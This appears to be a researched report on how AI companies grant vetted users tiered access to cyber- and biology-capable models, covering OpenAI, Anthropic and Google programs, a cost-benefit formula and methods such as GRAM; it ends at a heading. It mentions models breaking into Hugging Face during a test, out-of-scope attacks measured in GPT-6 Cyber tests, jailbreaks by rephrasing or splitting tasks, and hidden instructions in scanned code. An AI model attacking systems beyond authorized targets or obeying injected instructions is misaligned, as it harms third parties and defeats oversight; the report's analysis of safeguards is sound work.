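The idea predates the current programs. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers were asking the wrong question when they debated which models and code to publish. He wrote that information about a dual-use technology has no "sweet spot", because users either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft, for example, once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text because it feared offensive output, but anyone who found a substitute for that code had a working chatbot.

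Shevlane's alternative was to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people use it from there, with vetting and different terms for different groups. He anticipated the main objection, that this concentrates power in companies with a product to sell, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He added that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it.

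Structured access was mostly about preventing harm. In 2025 a proposal for cybersecurity under the name "differential access" added a second aim, giving defenders a lead over attackers. It offers developers three options:

- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities, means open availability and active help for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt the tools.
- **Manage Access**, for the middle range, means tiers, with fewer safeguards for better-vetted users.
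- **Deny by Default**, for the most dangerous capabilities, restricts use to a few defenders under close supervision.

Even the strictest option gives some defenders access, so that they are prepared when an attacker steals or builds a similar model. A developer chooses among the options based on what the model can do, how securely a defender can handle it, and how many other people depend on that defender. Schools, water utilities and small hospitals are frequent targets, but they qualify last for the strongest tools because they have few security staff. The proposal addresses this by favoring software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others.

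Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, extend tiered access to AI generally. Their three tiers, for learning, exploration and full-scale frontier work, range from anonymous use of open-weight models to recorded access for vetted organizations. They assess a system's capability, autonomy, field of work, and declared use and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. The bigger change is that they would have regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, run the tiers. Shevlane had left open who should do this, and companies now do it themselves.

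### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, argued that restrictions had hindered honest work because requests are often ambiguous. OpenAI also expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its tools first. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

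Anthropic first considered how much damage an attack on each partner could do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on June 2, announced the addition of about 150 organizations to an initial group of roughly 50, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards good enough to release these capabilities generally. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers in place.

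OpenAI mainly asks whether an applicant is a legitimate defender, so small firms and independent researchers can qualify. Anthropic at first asked how much the public would gain from a particular defender having the model. That approach keeps the group small enough for Anthropic to know its members, but it requires Anthropic to judge whose security matters most, and OpenAI says it wants to avoid that kind of central decision.

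Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer it. A customer who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, cannot ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without being able to prompt it. This gives many defenders the benefit with much less vetting, though it suits routine patching better than open-ended investigation. Some risk remains because, as Anthropic notes, attackers can sometimes work backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

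The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals for its lowest tier, and OpenAI keeps its least restricted models for a higher tier. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that under both approaches, AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Objective criteria reduce that power only somewhat, because the company still writes them.

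### When unlocking a group pays

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. All the numbers here are illustrative, and none is an estimate of real risk.

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to give a group of users a low-refusal model. Let *m* be the share of the group that is malicious, *b* the benefit from each honest user, and *h* the harm each malicious user would do with the model. Some of that harm would happen anyway with other tools, so let *u* be the share that would not. Unlocking the group pays if

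(1 − *m*) · *b* > *m* · *u* · *h*

The left side is the average benefit per member of the group, and the right side is the average added harm. Equivalently, the odds that a user is malicious, *m*/(1 − *m*), must be lower than *b*/(*u* · *h*).

If *b* = 1, *h* = 10,000 and *u* = 0.5, the break-even odds are 1 to 5,000. A group with one malicious user in 1,000 has odds about five times too high. If the provider's vetting turns away 99% of malicious applicants and mistakenly rejects 20% of honest ones, the odds fall to about 1 to 80,000, well below break-even. The table shows the results for one million applicants in this case and two others.

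| Case | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Benefit | Added harm | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting, *h* = 10,000, *u* = 0.5 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 5,000,000 | No |
| Vetting, *h* = 10,000, *u* = 0.5 | 799,200 | 10 | 799,200 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Vetting, *h* = 1,000,000, *u* = 0.5 | 799,200 | 10 | 799,200 | 5,000,000 | No |
| Vetting, *h* = 1,000,000, *u* = 0.02 | 799,200 | 10 | 799,200 | 200,000 | Yes |

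In the third case, a more capable model lets one malicious user do a hundred times as much damage, so the same vetting of the same people is no longer good enough. In the fourth, free tools have caught up, so only 2% of the harm depends on this provider's model, and unlocking is worthwhile again. The right rule has changed twice while users' intentions have stayed the same. Two questions are therefore central to the dispute: how quickly free tools catch up in practice, and whether vetting works as well as the example assumes.

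How good the vetting must be also changes. If it still turns away 20% of honest applicants, it must stop at least 84% of malicious ones in the second case, about 99.8% in the third and 96% in the fourth.

People who favor wider access often point to a low *u*, but free tools that help attackers also help defenders. Hugging Face had an open-weight model to fall back on, so it lost some time and convenience when it was blocked. If free tools reduce *b* to 0.1 in the last case, the benefit drops to about 80,000 and unlocking fails again. The argument for wider access is strongest where attackers can get the same help elsewhere but defenders can get it only from the provider's model.

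The formula also shows why Anthropic's original selection makes sense. If giving one organization access is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the break-even odds in the third case rise from 1:500,000 to 1:500. OpenAI's approach depends more on keeping *m* very low across a large group in which most members contribute modestly.

The formula leaves out the risk of misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something its users did not intend. Verifying a user's identity does not address this risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user behind them, and OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

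### Whether vetting predicts intent

Vetting doesn't measure intent. Anthropic asks applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program* for things like proof of identity and, for offensive work, certifications or evidence of past testing. These are evidence of a job and of skill, but a skilled tester can also be a criminal. According to *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), passports and bank relationships "do not make an actor morally more trustworthy". They make a false identity harder to build and leave someone to hold accountable later.

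That can still reduce *m* a good deal. Many criminals will not give their real names, and those who give them have more to lose. But deterrence works poorly on people the law can't reach, or on a government that can set up a convincing company. An attacker with those resources is also likely to do more harm than average, so vetting could remove 99% of malicious applicants and leave far more than 1% of the harm.

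The share of malicious applicants before vetting is also uncertain. It may be higher than the share among users generally, because a low-refusal model attracts the people the provider wants to keep out. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, the vetting in the example would lower the odds only to about 1 to 8,000. That is enough in the second case, where the break-even odds are 1 to 5,000, but not in the fourth, where they are 1 to 20,000.

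### Whether defenders fix what they find

The benefit *b* comes mostly from repairs, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The early record of repairs looked poor. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched, according to its dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called this weird and criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust data it would not release.

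Some of that criticism came too early, when the program was under seven weeks old. The software industry usually allows 90 days between discovering a flaw and publishing it. But the number of fixed findings was still low after five months. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 202 across 113 projects in Anthropic's ledger. It also counted more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reported that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 findings, and that 13 of 27 severity ratings were too high.

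False alarms are only part of the explanation. The pseudonymous maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, had already fixed every bug found through early access to OpenAI's Daybreak when a scan by Anthropic produced 372 more reports. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), calls these reports well written and spotted no false positives. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours. Mozilla, by contrast, shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found in a single Firefox release, after more than 100 developers had worked for about two months.

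The benefit of access therefore depends heavily on how many people are available to check and fix flaws. Anthropic accepts that the shortage of such people is now the bottleneck, and in August it offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits pay for model time, which helps more with writing patches than with reviewing them. The figures above cover open-source projects, so they are weak evidence of what Glasswing partners fixed in their own code. OpenAI says its scanning tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws by April, so the poor ratio in Anthropic's figures may not hold everywhere.

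Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, notes that many companies take weeks or months to do so. Attackers can use that time. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reports that attackers are exploiting a critical flaw in file-server software found by AI-assisted research. Someone might have found that flaw anyway, but a discovery can make *b* negative for a while if attackers learn of it before most users have updated.

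### Whether anyone can estimate the harm

*u* is perhaps the easiest quantity in the formula to study, because a researcher can compare attackers with and without the help. Saebo and colleagues did this on a small scale by having two open-weight models play the attacker and build exploits, first from scratch and then with a working proof of concept. For the most dangerous class of proofs of concept, the help raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 of 27 to 26, and MiMo's from 21 of 27 to 26. So about two-fifths of DeepSeek's successes with help, and a fifth of MiMo's, depended on it. These were laboratory tasks on known flaws, and a human criminal might need more help or less, but the results at least give a plausible range for *u*.

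Experts find it harder to agree on how dangerous a given answer is. Three security researchers rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale of how much work it left for an attacker. Pairs of raters gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. They were judging only the technical step, and anyone estimating *h* would also have to guess who would use the exploit, against what, and how far the damage would spread. If a small fraction of attacks does most of the damage, past averages are of little use for predicting the next bad one.

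A hundredfold error in *h* was enough to reverse the conclusion in the example, and nobody can rule out an error of that size. A provider can still use the formula to calculate how much harm each malicious user could do, on average, before the program's total harm outweighs its benefit. With the vetting assumed above and *u* = 0.5, that limit is about 160,000 times the benefit from one honest user. If *u* falls to 0.02 and the benefit stays the same, the limit rises to about 4 million times that benefit.

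## How the cybersecurity access programs work

Providers sort applicants into tiers rather than estimating the odds that a particular applicant is malicious. They ask for more evidence in the higher tiers and keep the riskiest help for the fewest people. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, but OpenAI's tiers mainly determine which models will refuse a user less, while Anthropic gives every tier the same models and uses the tier to determine what work those models will do. The rules below applied at the start of December 2026, and both companies revise their rules often.

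### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, which OpenAI formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and investigating break-ins. Red adds advanced security assessments, in which the user attacks a system with its owner's permission. Companies, governments and individual adults can apply for Blue. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Red is for organizations, with exceptions for a few individuals.

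OpenAI sets out what each tier unlocks, model by model:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
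| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore removes fewer safeguards on the newest models than on earlier ones. In August, Blue users got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main general model at the time, without the classifier layer. Today, someone who has only Blue gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the public, and has to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

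The likely reason is that a more capable model calls for stricter vetting. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, but gave GPT-6 Astra its top rating, "Critical". OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, but so far it has done this only for those whose organizations also have Red approval.

After a company is approved, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular staff or for a particular software project, and the user must then switch it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, this switch is off by default. Through the API, the developer names the tier in the request, and on some newer models a request that leaves this out gets the standard safeguards. Programmers at an approved company can therefore do ordinary work under the standard safeguards, and the company is less likely to expose a low-refusal model by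 accident.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that the model went first to a small group of Red customers because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI expected to admit all Red customers within weeks, but at the end of November its rules still required them to get separate approval. API requests must also come from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen password alone is not enough to use the model from elsewhere.

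It is unclear how much protection the extra gate adds, because Red customers can already use Astra with fewer refusals. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, except on long tasks with many steps, where it was stronger. That difference may matter more than "broadly comparable" suggests, because long tasks are where a model can do the most without a skilled person guiding it.

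### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic reorganized its program into three tiers in October. All three include Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with cyber safeguards adjusted to the tier. Two kinds of work separate the tiers: penetration testing, which is an authorized attempt to break into a system, and red teaming, which imitates a real attacker more fully. Anthropic describes the tiers as follows:

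| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers, with permission; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
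| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team | Authorization to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access still blocks |

Red Team Access has the most detailed requirements. A company with its own red team must show that it has a serious security program, for example through a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, give the approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one piece of evidence of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. A government team must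 provide all of this except the proof of a security program.

Specialized Access is for the few teams that attack systems such as power grids in order to test them. Running such a system does not qualify an operator for this tier, and Anthropic expects most operators to use Defense Access instead. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

Security conditions also become stricter in the higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organization must attest that its staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, and that it replaces its API keys (the credentials its software uses) at least every seven days. From December 15, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. An attestation is only a statement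 by the applicant and doesn't show how well these rules work in practice.

Some requests remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- anything requested with a stated malicious intent

These bans can block legitimate work, since a bank might want to test whether its website could survive a denial-of-service attack. The ban on stated malicious intent catches only people who admit what they are doing. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier is supposed to allow. The program does not change safeguards in other fields, so even a Specialized user gets no extra help with biology.

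### One small firm applies

Suppose a three-year-old company has five penetration testers who test the websites of regional retailers. It has a good local reputation but no formal accreditation. It pays for a Claude Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access. To apply for Red Team Access, it must move to Claude Enterprise or the developer console, where an owner or administrator submits one application for the whole firm.

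The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying proves their identity. It then has to show that it really does this work. Anthropic accepts any one of four proofs in the firm's own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalog
- full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalog
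- a recognized testing accreditation

This firm has none of them, so it takes a route meant for smaller companies. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. It also needs a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. An honest small firm would probably already have these. The security conditions may be harder to meet, since a five-person company might never have run background checks or managed its testers' laptops.

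While it waits, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. An approved applicant still has to set up a separate workspace in the developer console, because Anthropic does not allow program access in the default workspace. Only people on the team named in the application may join. Five testers fit within the cap of 75 people, but administrators also count toward it, and a large firm that exceeds the cap loses access in every workspace until it complies.

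At this point, the firm can attack its own website, but it cannot yet do the client work for which it applied. Client work counts as "external use" and needs a second approval, usually as a managed service. The firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may never prompt the model or see its raw output. The second approval takes about a week, so the whole process would take about three weeks if Anthropic met both of its targets. Serving clients without this approval is grounds for removal.

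Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. This restriction prevents one vetted company from selling access to thousands of unvetted ones.

The firm could also apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI asks about the organization, its security skills and its intended work, and considers identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor could favor a large supplier over a firm that tests local shops. OpenAI allows users to test systems they do not own if the owner has explicitly authorized the tests. But it limits Daybreak to internal use and bars it from "customer-facing workflows", so a careful firm would ask OpenAI before using it on a client contract. Companies that want to build Daybreak into something they sell must go through a separate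 partner program.

Freelance penetration testers have a harder time getting access, because individuals can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and neither is meant for penetration testing. A freelancer could set up a company, but Anthropic's small-firm route requires either two certified testers or a recent CVE credit in the company's name.

### Google's program and access through cloud companies

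Google selects defenders mainly by the importance of what they protect, as Anthropic did in the early months of Glasswing. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications services and other high-priority defenders. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presents the program as an alternative to huge general models, which are costly and hard to control, and small open-weight models, which may struggle with complex repairs. The news aggregator ThreatCluster reports in *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) that the program has over 650 partners and that its tools include a specialized model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and a patching tool, CodeMender.

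Google has also used Fairwind to decide who gets a general model first. In September, it gave selected partners Gemini 4 Argon without the cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

Customers can also use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud, or Anthropic's program through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but OpenAI or Anthropic still has to approve them. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from its data-retention rule.

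### OpenAI's test of advanced requests

The effect of each level of access shows up in OpenAI's August test of advanced attack requests. OpenAI published these completion rates, including one for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

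OpenAI wanted a new model because GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five requests, although users had to pass vetting to get it. Security researchers had complained about this. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests, so the half-point gap between Blue and the public version could be due to chance.

One published example asks for a complete program that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Because those cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, a tester might use the program to show a client what a break-in would expose, and a thief could use it to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, even though nothing in the request indicates who is asking or why, while the other three configurations refused. OpenAI therefore relies almost entirely on approving the right customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber and on noticing misuse later.

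The test includes no requests that the model should refuse even from an approved user. A model that gave users everything they asked for, even help with extortion, would have scored 100%. The 95.0% therefore shows that retraining removed refusals, but not whether GPT-5.6-Cyber still distinguishes authorized testing from crime. The CyberDualEval study tested both safe and risky requests, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by complying.

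Compliance is also a poor guide to the quality of the help. In another OpenAI test, which had models search a code repository for flaws and report on them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it was built from. OpenAI attributes this to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits in ExploitGym, a set of controlled environments. A security team that mainly needs clear reports could reasonably prefer Blue, even though Blue scores very low in the completion test.

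The test also did not measure how much a patient attacker could get from the public model by rephrasing, splitting up the task or using a jailbreak.

### Four ways to give users different powers

Once a provider has decided whom to trust, it needs a technical way to give those users more access than everyone else. The methods differ in what a public user who finds a jailbreak can access.

| Method | Example | What a jailbreak of the public version could reach |
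|---|---|---|
| Switch off a classifier | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | The full ability of the model, if the user also gets past its trained refusals |
| Train a separate model | GPT-5.6-Cyber | The abilities of the general model, but not skills added only to the separate one |
| Build removable capabilities into one model | A research method called GRAM | Whatever the rest of the model has learned about the subject |
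| Offer only findings and patches | Claude Security | Whatever the product's interface lets through |

#### Switching off a classifier

Switching off a classifier is the simplest method, since the provider runs one model for everyone and can change the setting for each request. The effect depends on how much the model is still trained to refuse. In OpenAI's completion test, removing the classifier made little difference. Anthropic relies more on classifiers, which distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

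#### Training a separate model

A company can train a separate model to refuse less, learn new skills, and limit which targets it acts on. After its models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorized. The launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents this as one of the model's main features.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber by giving it a hard assignment and surrounding it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counted as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions added, OpenAI saw no violations by the new model. The test draws on the incident that prompted the training, so the model may do better on it than on a test with a different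 design. But the test does address the risk of misalignment, which identity checks do not.

Separate models also need upkeep. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of 2026, and the company will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. Between cybersecurity releases, approved customers may have to choose either an older specialized model or a newer general one.

#### Removing a capability from the model itself

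Classifiers and trained refusals are meant to keep people from using a dangerous ability that remains in the model. A provider could instead train one model without cybersecurity texts and another with them, but every extra combination of subjects would require another full training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get the same result from a single run, called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic.

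A language model processes text through many layers, and each layer contains a block of numbers that the model adjusts as it learns. GRAM keeps this core block and adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core block, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the provider leaves that module on and 0 if it removes it. The provider could leave the cybersecurity module on for a vetted security firm and remove it for the public.

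For this to work, knowledge of each subject has to end up in that subject's module. When the model trains on a cybersecurity paper, both the core and the cybersecurity module process it. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the core learned from such papers only half the time. Letting the core learn more would make the full model better at the subject, but would also spread the knowledge into the core, which the provider can't remove. On ordinary text the core always learns, and a random module is included 20% of the time so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

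Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The training data included 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. They compared the model with separate models trained without the excluded subjects. GRAM performed close to those models on general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed, and used a fifth of the training compute.

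They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separate models did. A method that tries to erase knowledge after training did much worse, because the extra training restored most of what it had erased. An attacker with more data or computing power should still expect to recover part of the missing knowledge, even from a model never trained on the subject.

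Modules also combine well. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a virologist could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Roland and colleagues tested an alternative, training small add-ons after the core model is finished. This approach performed about as well with one add-on, but generally got worse when several were active together.

GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers labeled only half of the training data by subject. They scored each model with a subject removed by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 0 is ideal, and 1 means that nothing was removed. GRAM scored 0.60, while the separate models and the add-on method both scored 0.85. Once a module has begun to specialize, it seems to absorb unlabeled text on the same subject too, which matters because no company can expect to label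 all its training data correctly.

But at 0.60, a model with the module removed still predicted the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Part of that ability comes from general knowledge of language, which helps with any subject. In separate experiments with fully labeled data, removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each and have not tested the method at the scale of leading models. They measured how well the models predicted text, and do not know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation.

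GRAM is also hard to apply to cybersecurity because it separates knowledge by subject, and attackers and defenders draw on much the same subject. Removing everything the model learned from cybersecurity papers would make it worse at finding and fixing flaws, so the public would lose the defensive help that Anthropic and OpenAI currently try to keep available. Separating offensive from defensive knowledge would require sorting the training texts that way, and many texts contain both. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap this much. The method looks more promising for a narrow subject that few users need.

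#### Returning only findings and patches

A provider can also give customers a model's output without access to the model itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code. According to Anthropic, the customer selects a code repository and gets a list of flaws, each with its type, severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. If the customer wants to work on a fix interactively, the product switches to the models the organization already has access to. A person must approve every patch.

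Anthropic is applying the same idea to other companies' security products, which would run Mythos in the background for one defined task. The Cyber Verification Program's rules for client work also follow this idea, since an approved firm's customers receive only reviewed deliverables. OpenAI has a related tool in Codex that scans code continuously and prepares patches for review, but Codex users can also give the model other instructions.

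The provider still has to place some trust in the user, because a list of severe flaws is valuable to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but the same findings would help someone who had stolen a company's code or copied a widely used open-source project. The product also has to keep the model on task, because the scanned code could contain hidden instructions for the model. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its intended scope.

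A fixed product is also a poor fit for the five-person testing firm. Its clients pay it to try attacks that nobody planned for, such as combining two minor flaws with a badly configured server, and a list of suggested patches can't replace that. The firm needs to direct the model, so the provider has to decide whether to trust the firm.

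## How the biology access programs work

A virologist who wants a model's help has to win the provider's trust, just as a penetration tester does, but misplaced trust in a virologist could do far more harm. When criminals exploit a software flaw, the vendor can write a patch and send it to every affected machine. There is no comparably fast fix for a pathogen that is already spreading. A new vaccine takes months at best, and meanwhile the disease can reach people far from the original target.

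A single pandemic could therefore far exceed the limit in the earlier break-even example. In that example, the harm from unlocking outweighed the benefit once each malicious user did about 160,000 times as much harm as an honest user did good.

Two other differences make biology easier to control than cybersecurity. Security testers use exploits every day, but most biologists never need the most dangerous knowledge in their field, so a provider can withhold it without stopping much research. Many biologists also work under institutional biosafety review, in which a committee approves risky experiments in advance, and a provider can ask for evidence of that oversight. This evidence is imperfect because the committee reviews experiments, not questions to a chatbot, and a startup that works only on computers may have no committee.

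Biological advice also has no effect until someone carries it out in a laboratory, which is hard. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology-related lab work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, though there were signs of one on some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Today's models are also much stronger, so the trial is weak evidence against restricting them.

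### OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI trains a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for life scientists. According to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI launched it in April for US business customers, with Amgen and Moderna among the first, and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as the public GPT-5.5 model, trained further on life-sciences data and trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's cybersecurity refusals. But OpenAI does not run the automated monitors that would block a dangerous answer in real time, and it calls trusted access the primary safeguard.

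If an approved user gets past the trained refusals, the user receives the answer and OpenAI can act only afterward. It uses classifiers, account-level signals and, where available, specialist reviewers to look for signs of weapons work or for use that doesn't match the customer's approved purpose. OpenAI can then ask the customer for an explanation, narrow its access or revoke it.

The extra training seems to have added more skill in drug discovery than in dangerous biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test based on real lab protocols, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's biological risk tests, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on everything except troubleshooting experiments in virology, where it had no specific training. Much of the added risk therefore probably comes from the missing refusals and real-time block.

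OpenAI now divides GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a third route, which covers the company's general models.

| Route | Intended work | Models | How OpenAI watches use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Research | Frontier biology | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organizations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Less strictly than in Discovery |
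| Rosalind Discovery | Reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols, planning experiments | Rosalind 5.5 with safeguards specific to this tier | More strictly than in Research |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | The biology work described in the customer's application | OpenAI's general models | The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours |

The stronger model gets lighter monitoring, which makes sense only if the additional review for Research is good at keeping dangerous people out. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on October 30, 2026, includes new risk tests for the latest generation, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

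Organizations qualify by showing a legitimate research purpose and good internal controls. During the research preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked for a public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, protection against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The person applying also had to pass a government ID check. Under the current rules, an owner or administrator must give final approval, and individual staff then need permission to use the model. Customers may use it only for internal work, may not share credentials, and may not offer it to outsiders through their own products.

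Universities and governments have separate routes to access. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic labs in October. Only labs at US universities are eligible, and the lab's principal investigator or designated lead must apply. Approval of one lab does not extend to the rest of the university. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers access to government and allied teams working on things like outbreak response and medical countermeasures.

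### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

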